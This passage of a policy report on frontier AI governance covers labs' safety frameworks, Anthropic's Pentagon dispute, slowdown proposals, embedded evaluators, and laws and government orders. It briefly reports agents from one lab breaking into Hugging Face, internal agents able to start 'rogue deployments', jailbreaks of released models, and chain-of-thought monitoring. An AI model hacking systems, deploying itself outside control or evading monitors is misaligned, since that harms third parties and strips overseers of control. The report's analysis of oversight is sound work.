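Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is the most dangerous situation in the race model. Anthropic couldn't then claim that it had a clear lead or that all its competitors were careful. A single company like xAI, where the Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, could therefore release Anthropic from both promises by getting close enough. xAI's models came fairly close in the summer of 2026 before falling back.

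Anthropic softened this in April. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in July keeps the two promises and adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases. That is a statement of intent, so nobody could show that Anthropic had broken it. The wording may soon matter, because Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic activated part of the policy just before its November listing.

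The other three companies had written competitors into their safety frameworks earlier, as the table shows.

| Developer | Pledge | How competitors affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training if safeguards fall behind. February 2026: delay in two situations | Both situations depend on how close or how careful competitors are |
| OpenAI | December 2023: stop developing a model if its risk remains "critical" after safeguards | From April 2025, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards |
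| Google DeepMind | May 2024: may put development on hold if safeguards are inadequate | From February 2025, Google may make its own use of the framework depend on whether other developers adopt similar rules |
| Meta | February 2025: stop developing a model if it can't reduce a "critical" risk | The risk counts only if Meta's model "uniquely" makes the harm possible |

The companies' reasons are similar. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Google argues that some precautions do little for society unless every developer takes them. OpenAI's clause is based on the idea that its restraint prevents less harm once another developer has released an equally dangerous system. OpenAI also promised to confirm that the risk had changed,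 announce any adjustment publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. Meta's word "uniquely" has a similar effect, since a model adds little danger if people can already get the same help elsewhere.

This reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. If a terrorist can get instructions for a weapon from one company's model, a second company protects few people by withholding its own. But if the danger is that a developer loses control of its model, each new model adds a separate chance of disaster, and another company's recklessness doesn't make Anthropic's model safer. Anthropic's argument also requires competitors to be more careless than the race forces them to be. In the model of the race, a close follower that fears disaster as much as the leader would win with fairly good precautions.

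In announcing its new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons besides competition. The first was the difficulty of telling when a model becomes dangerous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. The second was that governments had moved more slowly than it hoped. The third was that one company alone might be unable to take some of the precautions the old policy implied. Anthropic cites the think tank RAND, which judged that security good enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

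Anthropic's spokespeople emphasize competition more. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports a company statement citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

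The order of events fits the idea that companies without a safety mission weaken everyone's commitments. Google and Meta began to account for competitors in their safety frameworks in February 2025, OpenAI did so two months later, and Anthropic followed a year after that. But four cases are too few to establish the cause, and much of the pressure on Anthropic came from another mission-driven lab, since OpenAI was one of its two closest competitors in early 2026. Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up its promise before any competitor had forced it to choose.

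People close to Anthropic disagree about how much it gave up. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that earlier versions of the policy had warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. The writer concedes that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that. In the LessWrong discussion of the post, a commenter replied that Anthropic employees had told them more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company.

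If the commenter is right, the old promise was weaker in writing than in conversation, and people relied on the conversations. That makes later promises less credible too. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some outsiders now consider labs' safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

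Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested a different kind of commitment, a limit on what a customer may do with a model. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. That would have left the law as the only limit on the military's use of Claude, and there is little law specific to AI surveillance or AI weapons.

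Talks between Anthropic and the Pentagon failed in early 2026, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI quickly reached its own agreement. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said that its contract and technical controls still ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. xAI also accepted all lawful use. Some employees of competing labs signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

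Besides ending one contract, the designation restricted the military's use of Claude. It also barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, which threatened Anthropic's sales to other companies. The department had relied on two legal grounds, and Anthropic challenged them in two courts.

Two courts ruled differently on the designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one of them (Weinger 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one, and the majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court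 upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

Competitors did not get Anthropic to change its limits, but they made those limits matter less, because the Pentagon could buy similar models from companies that asked for fewer restrictions. OpenAI is a mission-driven lab and still took the work, which is a reason not to rely on a company's legal form. But OpenAI insisted that it kept similar limits, which suggests that Anthropic's refusal had some influence, since OpenAI evidently thought it had to explain where it stood.

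The case also shows that a government can make keeping a commitment cost a company far more than the market would. Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract, but a designation that made every defence contractor choose between Claude and Pentagon work could have cost it much more. A weaker lab might have given in.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also strengthen commitments. In his "race to the top", a careful company shows that a precaution is practical, and others copy it to avoid looking worse. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes three ways this can happen. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes. Competitors match good practices because those practices attract talented staff. When a developer shares detailed analyses of its risks, the public can oversee the industry better.

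His main evidence comes from recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Almost every time, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few candidates say this. He gives no figures or named examples, and only the companies that lost the candidates could confirm his account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may exaggerate how much they care about the practice and so mislead the other companies.

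Safety frameworks are better evidence, because outsiders can check the dates. Anthropic published its policy in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Anthropic also says that some companies have since adopted filters like its own against bioweapons questions, and that laws in California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish such frameworks. But the British government had asked the leading companies to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, so some of them might have written one without Anthropic's example.

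The filters also show that a commitment can survive competition if it doesn't cost too much to keep. Anthropic's policy required it to build them before releasing models that might help an amateur make a biological or chemical weapon. It activated these protections in May 2025 and says the cost was reasonable. Its new policy keeps them but drops the promise that could have stopped the whole company. Armstrong and colleagues predict something similar, since the risk in their model falls when a team gains very little by skimping on safety. A lab that publishes a cheap way to make models safer therefore helps even if no one's motives change.

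But companies don't copy every safeguard available to them. In July 2026, models from Google and SpaceX were still vulnerable to attacks that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards withstood, although the defences were known. Companies can also copy weaker commitments. Google, Meta and OpenAI had added conditions about competitors to their safety policies before Anthropic did, and Anthropic's new policy gives every other developer a respectable example to cite. A company with a reputation for caution probably does more damage by weakening a promise than a company from which people expected little.

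Amodei also acknowledges that the race to the top works better for the leading company, but that being ahead speeds up everyone else. He says Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission, and he thinks its record supports the strategy. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic is pulling its competitors into two races, one toward safety and one toward superintelligence. If the "top" is still far from safe enough, as he believes, that is a bad trade. He also points to Amodei's remark that a company can set an example from second place, though less powerfully. If so, leading makes the example only slightly stronger while speeding up the race.

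Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on how close competitors would be without Anthropic. OpenAI and Google have each led within the past year, so the frontier would probably move almost as fast if Anthropic dropped to third, which supports Amodei's argument. But OpenAI has released several models within weeks of a competitor's, which suggests that competition speeds up its releases.

### Calls to slow down

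On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier lab to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In late July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging Washington to support an international framework that could slow development. The signatories, who included staff at Google and Meta, wrote that no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the petition's wording.

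Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each does better by refusing, whatever the others do. Armstrong and colleagues' race model is less bleak. In it, everyone has some reason to fear a disaster, and the leader can be fairly careful if its lead is large or its follower doesn't mind losing very much. If the race model is closer to the truth, the labs have more freedom to slow down alone than the petition suggests.

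In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published on his website on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks an extra year or two for safety research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

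His plan has three steps, and the conditions get harder at each one:

- Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that parts of this are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between competitors.
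- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. In his later essay he adds that the United States should keep its export controls, which limit China's access to advanced chips.

Only the first step is unconditional. It lets outsiders check whether a company is keeping a promise to go slower, but it doesn't slow anything down itself. Checking matters because no competitor would rely on a promise it couldn't check.

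Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's call for a slowdown. They gave up little by supporting it, because a company that is behind gains if the leader slows down, and a conditional call commits nobody until the conditions are met. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, and he points out that Amodei was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when he asked for it to slow down. A slowdown that kept the companies in their current order would suit Anthropic. That is a reason to want somebody else to set the pace, though it doesn't show that Amodei is wrong about the danger.

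On 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic took some steps that did slow it down. It had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the files that contain the trained model) from theft. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company was not responding to a security incident or a credible worry about one. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

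This is better evidence of restraint than the labs' pauses in August, which followed break-ins by their own agents. Anthropic acted before an accident and without announcing a matching promise from OpenAI or Google. Its executives had said in February that a company couldn't sensibly promise to do roughly what Anthropic has now done. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", and he is right. The American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and some recent leads have lasted less than a month.

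Anthropic's shares rose about 8%, to $98.85, in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. This is weak evidence, because it covers only one morning's trading and the delay affects a model that Anthropic couldn't have sold for months anyway. Still, it counts against the prediction that public shareholders would rule out such decisions.

Anthropic's other new promise is much smaller. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei, its chief executive, calls this an experiment and a first step toward a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days of every company, at least four times as long. The difference roughly measures how much competition shortens the pause Anthropic will accept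 alone.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds even the principle inadequate. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50 km/h. After reading Amodei's November essay, he changed the 50 to 85. In his illustration, AI needs six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level, and the waiting periods add only 84 days in total. Häggström wants AI development to stop. Amodei considers a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

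Anthropic will soon have to decide whether to extend its six-week delay. Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying he could do so "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027. OpenAI and Google may have released stronger models by then, which would make a second six-week delay more damaging to Anthropic than the first.

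## Who could oversee safety if the leading companies had no safety mission?

Outside checks on AI developers would matter more if ordinary companies led, whether or not those checks need the developer's consent. Anthropic has a trust that can replace directors, and OpenAI has a foundation that can halt a release, but SpaceX and Meta have neither. Laws in California and the European Union already cover ordinary companies as well as mission-driven labs, and in June 2026 the US government forced a leading model off the market within hours. But the laws mostly require companies to publish and follow safety plans that they write themselves, and officials depend on developers for much of what they know about unreleased models.

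### Checks that need the developer's consent

A safety framework is the weakest of these checks because the developer can rewrite it, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pause commitment. An external evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or inspects its safety work, can at least publish information the company would have left out.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from the nonprofit evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is for evaluators to understand the company's systems almost as well as the company does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. Anthropic can make METR redact certain sensitive findings but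 cannot veto its conclusions (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic's other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

METR's first big assessment under this arrangement came out on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes eleven weeks of work by the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Anthropic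 redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

The assessment still gave the public new information. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less sure in a private version of the report, which METR read, and called it plausible that the speedup had passed that factor. METR calculated from that version's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The difference matters because Anthropic's February safety policy used a doubling, measured against an older baseline, to decide when a model counts as highly capable.

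Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the blogger Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison because Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes, while a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Gyges also argues that METR is too small and too close to the people it inspects. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Six people is certainly few for about 5,300 employees. But Gyges wrote before the November assessment, which suggests that METR can correct what Anthropic tells the public even if it can't stop anything the company does.

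OpenAI made similar agreements in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, and Transluce and Goodfire, which study how models work internally. Each has an agreed scope, so none is free to pursue a concern outside it. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if customers were already using the model when the findings appeared.

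Among ordinary companies, Google and Meta have come closest to outside safety oversight. Like Anthropic and OpenAI, both gave METR access to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", which run without the company's control, but could not have made them hard to shut down. Google and Meta accepted this fairly intrusive inspection without a mission structure, but it was a single exercise, and METR could repeat it in late 2026, as it planned, only if they agreed again.

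Three ordinary companies, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, agreed in 2026 to let the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release (RTTNews, *U.S. Government Steps Up AI Oversight With New Testing Agreements*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements.

The White House has since asked for more. On 29 September, Trump and technology executives signed an accord in which the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported. The accord had no dates until December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now promised:

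- By 31 December 2026, each will hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

Anthropic and OpenAI had arguably met the first deadline already, so SpaceX has the most left to do. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there. But the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. None of the listed commitments requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or to hire an auditor as independent as METR, so a company could keep its promise by hiring a friendly consultancy as late as 30 December.

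### Laws in California, New York and the European Union

Three laws apply to frontier developers whatever their corporate form, and all three set thresholds by the number of computing operations used to train a model.

| Law | Developers covered | Applies from | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations; the main duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new frontier model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
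| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with the same computing and revenue thresholds as California | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, rules for models with systemic risk | Anyone who offers such a model in the EU, wherever they are based; the law presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026 | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

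The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, gives companies one way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to write a safety framework, report to the EU's AI Office on each new model and, in most cases, have independent outsiders test it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act, so refusing mainly means that it has to prove its compliance another way.

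The American penalties are tiny for companies of this size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $1 million about every eight minutes. The European penalty is serious. It would be about $1 billion, based on the $33 billion that Anthropic earned in the first nine months of 2026. But delaying a major model for three months could cost Anthropic many times more. A company that cared only about money would therefore pay the fine and release the model, even if it were certain to be caught. European regulators can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which is a stronger threat than the fine.

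SB 53 turns a company's safety promises into legal duties, but the company chooses the promises. The law sets no level of danger above which a developer must stop. A developer can weaken its safety framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was in force when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in February 2026, but it did not require Anthropic to keep the commitment. A company without a safety mission could comply by writing a framework that promises little and following it.

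SB 53 also limits which incidents companies must report. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, although some kinds of deception by a model also count. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under the law to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, which injured nobody. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would go further by counting any loss of control.

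SB 53 gives officials a source of information besides the company's managers by protecting employees who report catastrophic dangers. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about such dangers. The EU can demand documents and access to a model, and can fine a company that refuses. These powers are well suited to overseeing an unwilling company, but the EU has had them only since August 2026, too recently to judge how it will use them.

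Congress could also override state laws on AI model development. A discussion draft called the Great American AI Act would do so for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

### The US government's orders in the summer of 2026

The Trump administration had said it would not require licences for AI models, and in an executive order of 2 June it denied creating any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the government effectively recalled a model.

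Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with strong safeguards against hacking, and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. On 12 June, an order under export control law barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, called this the first known American use of export controls for this purpose.

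Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that other public models could find the same flaws. It argued that applying this standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

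The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff to help test them and computing power for research.

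Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked, not ordered, OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 while they built a testing framework. On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says the company agreed because this seemed the best route to a broad release within weeks, but that it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a wider launch on 8 July.

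OpenAI could in theory have refused. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the order against Anthropic made refusal unrealistic, so the government now licenses frontier models without any law from Congress. That seems a fair description of June and July. The rules are also secret. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House finished its framework for vetting models in August but shared the details only with a select group of companies.

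These interventions show that the government can move faster than any trust or foundation has. Anthropic lost access to its best product for almost three weeks, and its charter and investors had no influence on the decision. The government could have given SpaceX or Meta the same order. But export controls are a clumsy safety tool, because a company that could verify its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans, and its American staff could have kept using the model for research, including research on more powerful models.

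An unwritten standard also lets officials treat companies differently, and a safety check that depends on the president's goodwill could be much weaker for a company he likes. The Center for American Progress points out that the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court, and warns that a president could block one company's model while approving a favoured competitor's. There is no proof that this happened in June. Still, The Straits Times reported that SpaceX, Google and Meta were listed as sponsors of an event launching a government AI tool on the day of the September accord.

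### Three bills in Congress

Three pending bills would give this power a legal basis. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a testing regime and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | Conditions for release |
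|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government safety standards; the Commerce Secretary can block a release |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff | Independent verification organisations | The developer needs approval for each advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Representative Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block dangerous models |

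The SAFE AI Act would go furthest toward oversight that doesn't depend on a developer's consent. Evaluators whom the company couldn't dismiss would test its models both before it used them internally and before it sold them. CAISI could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow and a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties, as in the Hugging Face attack.

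MONITOR's licensing rule is simpler to enforce at release, since a model without approval is clearly illegal, but it does less about models a company does not release. Both MONITOR and FRONTIER also rely on private verifiers, who may go easy on developers if the developers choose and pay them. Credit-rating agencies had that problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created risky securities also paid for the ratings.

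CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, doesn't have the staff or computing power to test frontier models on the scale that large companies can, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*, which cites Jessica Ji of Georgetown University. Unless Congress paid for both, the evaluators inside a company would end up running that company's tests on its chips.

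A company's safety mission does not guarantee that it will welcome outside control over its own releases. Anthropic has called for strong regulation, but in October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make dangerous releases harder to prevent than they are under current law.

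Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor so far. Unfinished bills lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help, but Trump would still have to sign any bill or Congress would have to override his veto.

### Lawsuits and securities rules

Anyone whom a model injures can sue its developer without asking a regulator. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's suit over her son's death go ahead against Character.AI and Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders. Lawsuits can force a company to hand over documents and make its executives testify under oath, as Musk's suit did with OpenAI's president. But the companies agreed to settle the Florida case in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence, and settlements usually keep documents private.

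Victims also have to prove that the model caused the harm, which is difficult when only the developer has the records. A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, addresses this problem. It treats software as a product, and if a company fails to disclose court-ordered evidence, the court will presume that the product was defective. That gives a secretive company a good reason to cooperate, but only after someone has been harmed.

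Securities law works earlier, because a listed company must tell investors about important risks before they lose money. Anthropic warned in a share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatic AI acceleration. SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet must also disclose such risks. They must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor.

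A large, diversified company can more easily avoid disclosure under this test. An accident costing $1 billion would equal about 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but only about 0.5% of Meta's 2025 revenue of around $200 billion, so Meta could more easily conclude that its investors didn't need to know. And because investors care about losses to the company, a danger that falls mainly on other people may never count as material.

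### If SpaceX, Meta or a Chinese company took the lead

The next table shows which checks would still apply. "Optional" means that the company could refuse or withdraw.

| Check | SpaceX | Meta | A Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Optional; has promised to hire an auditor | Optional; has promised to hire an auditor and once gave METR access | Optional; none signed the White House accord |
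| California and New York laws | Yes | Yes | Only if it is large enough and does business there |
| EU AI Act | Yes; signed the code's safety chapter | Yes; refused the code | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU |
| US export control order | Yes | Yes | Generally no, if it builds and runs the model abroad |
| Liability suits | Yes | Yes | In principle, but victims may struggle to collect |
| Securities disclosure | Yes, in the US | Yes, in the US | Alibaba in the US and Hong Kong, Z.ai in Hong Kong; DeepSeek and Moonshot are private |

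Nearly all oversight that doesn't require a company's consent would still apply to SpaceX and Meta, because both have staff, offices and customers in places where courts have jurisdiction. The main loss would be the evaluators, although the White House accord gives both companies a standard to meet on evaluation.

Western regulators would find it much harder to oversee a leading company based in China. DeepSeek and Moonshot release open-weight models, so an order to withdraw one would not remove the copies that people had already downloaded. The EU AI Act's exemptions for free, open models don't cover those with systemic risk, but a fine would do little to deter a company with no property in Europe. The US government could ban a Chinese model from official devices or tighten chip exports, but neither step would make the model safer.

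China's government could still oversee a leading Chinese company. Since August 2023, it has required security assessments and registration for many public AI services, and it can stop a company far more easily than an American court can. But those rules have focused mostly on political content, and foreigners would struggle to tell whether Chinese officials had also checked for the dangers that METR looks for.

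### Can the law replace a willing company?

One view is that a company's mission doesn't matter if the law is good. Passengers don't ask whether an airline has a public purpose, because regulators certify its aircraft and can ground them. The June order shows that a government can also stop an AI model from being used. A law also stays in force when a company changes its chief executive, whereas a voluntary practice may not. And if every company has to take the same precautions, a careful one no longer falls behind its competitors by taking them.

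Existing law has not yet closed the safety gap between companies. When the Future of Life Institute compared xAI and Anthropic in June 2026, their safety scores were far apart even though California's law covered both. The law was only five months old, so this is early evidence. But xAI had also never published the reports that Nevada required of it, and such requirements do little if nobody checks that companies meet them.

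The opposing view is that regulators can't enforce rules about dangers they can't detect. A government can demand a company's test results, but a company that doesn't want bad news can run easy tests, or none. Aircraft inspectors have decades of crash records and agreed methods of measurement, while AI evaluators are still working out how to tell when a model is dangerous and often need help from the developer's best researchers. The November assessment of Anthropic relied on interviews, internal data and a private report, none of which a hostile company would have volunteered.

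This argument is much stronger for private models than for public ones. Amazon's researchers found the gap in Fable 5's safeguards by using the model, and FAR.AI broke the safeguards on Grok and Gemini in a similar way. Neither needed access to the developer's research. Outsiders can't test a model that a company uses only to build its next model, and Amodei and METR now see some of the greatest risk in such models. An uncooperative leading company could keep officials uninformed about them for months.

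Companies can cooperate with oversight without having a safety mission, as Google and Meta did when they gave METR access in early 2026. Anthropic has such a mission but still withheld evidence from the public. Inspectors with a legal right of entry would reduce the need to rely on either kind of company. The SAFE AI Act would create such inspectors. Its provision letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would not begin until July 2028.

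## What would happen to the influence of safety-focused institutions?

Until governments have their own inspectors, much of what the public learns about frontier AI will come from people with no legal authority over the companies that build it. They work at nonprofit research groups, at evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, at the grant-makers that pay for much of this work, and on safety teams inside the developers. Many of them move between these jobs. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni describe careers of this kind in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter they wrote after OpenAI dismissed them in the autumn of 2026. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research.

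If profit-seeking companies took the lead, safety-focused institutions would lose some of their influence, probably most of all the kind that comes through private advice and pressure from staff. Their published research and public arguments would still reach SpaceX or Meta.

### Advice, research and public argument

Private advice works only if someone at the company wants it and has the authority to act on it. Balesni's last project at OpenAI shows how much goodwill this can take. He was trying to get several developers to promise not to build models whose reasoning humans can't monitor. Researchers can currently catch some misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. According to the letter, he discussed the project with board members and senior executives, and it required constant contact with people outside the company.

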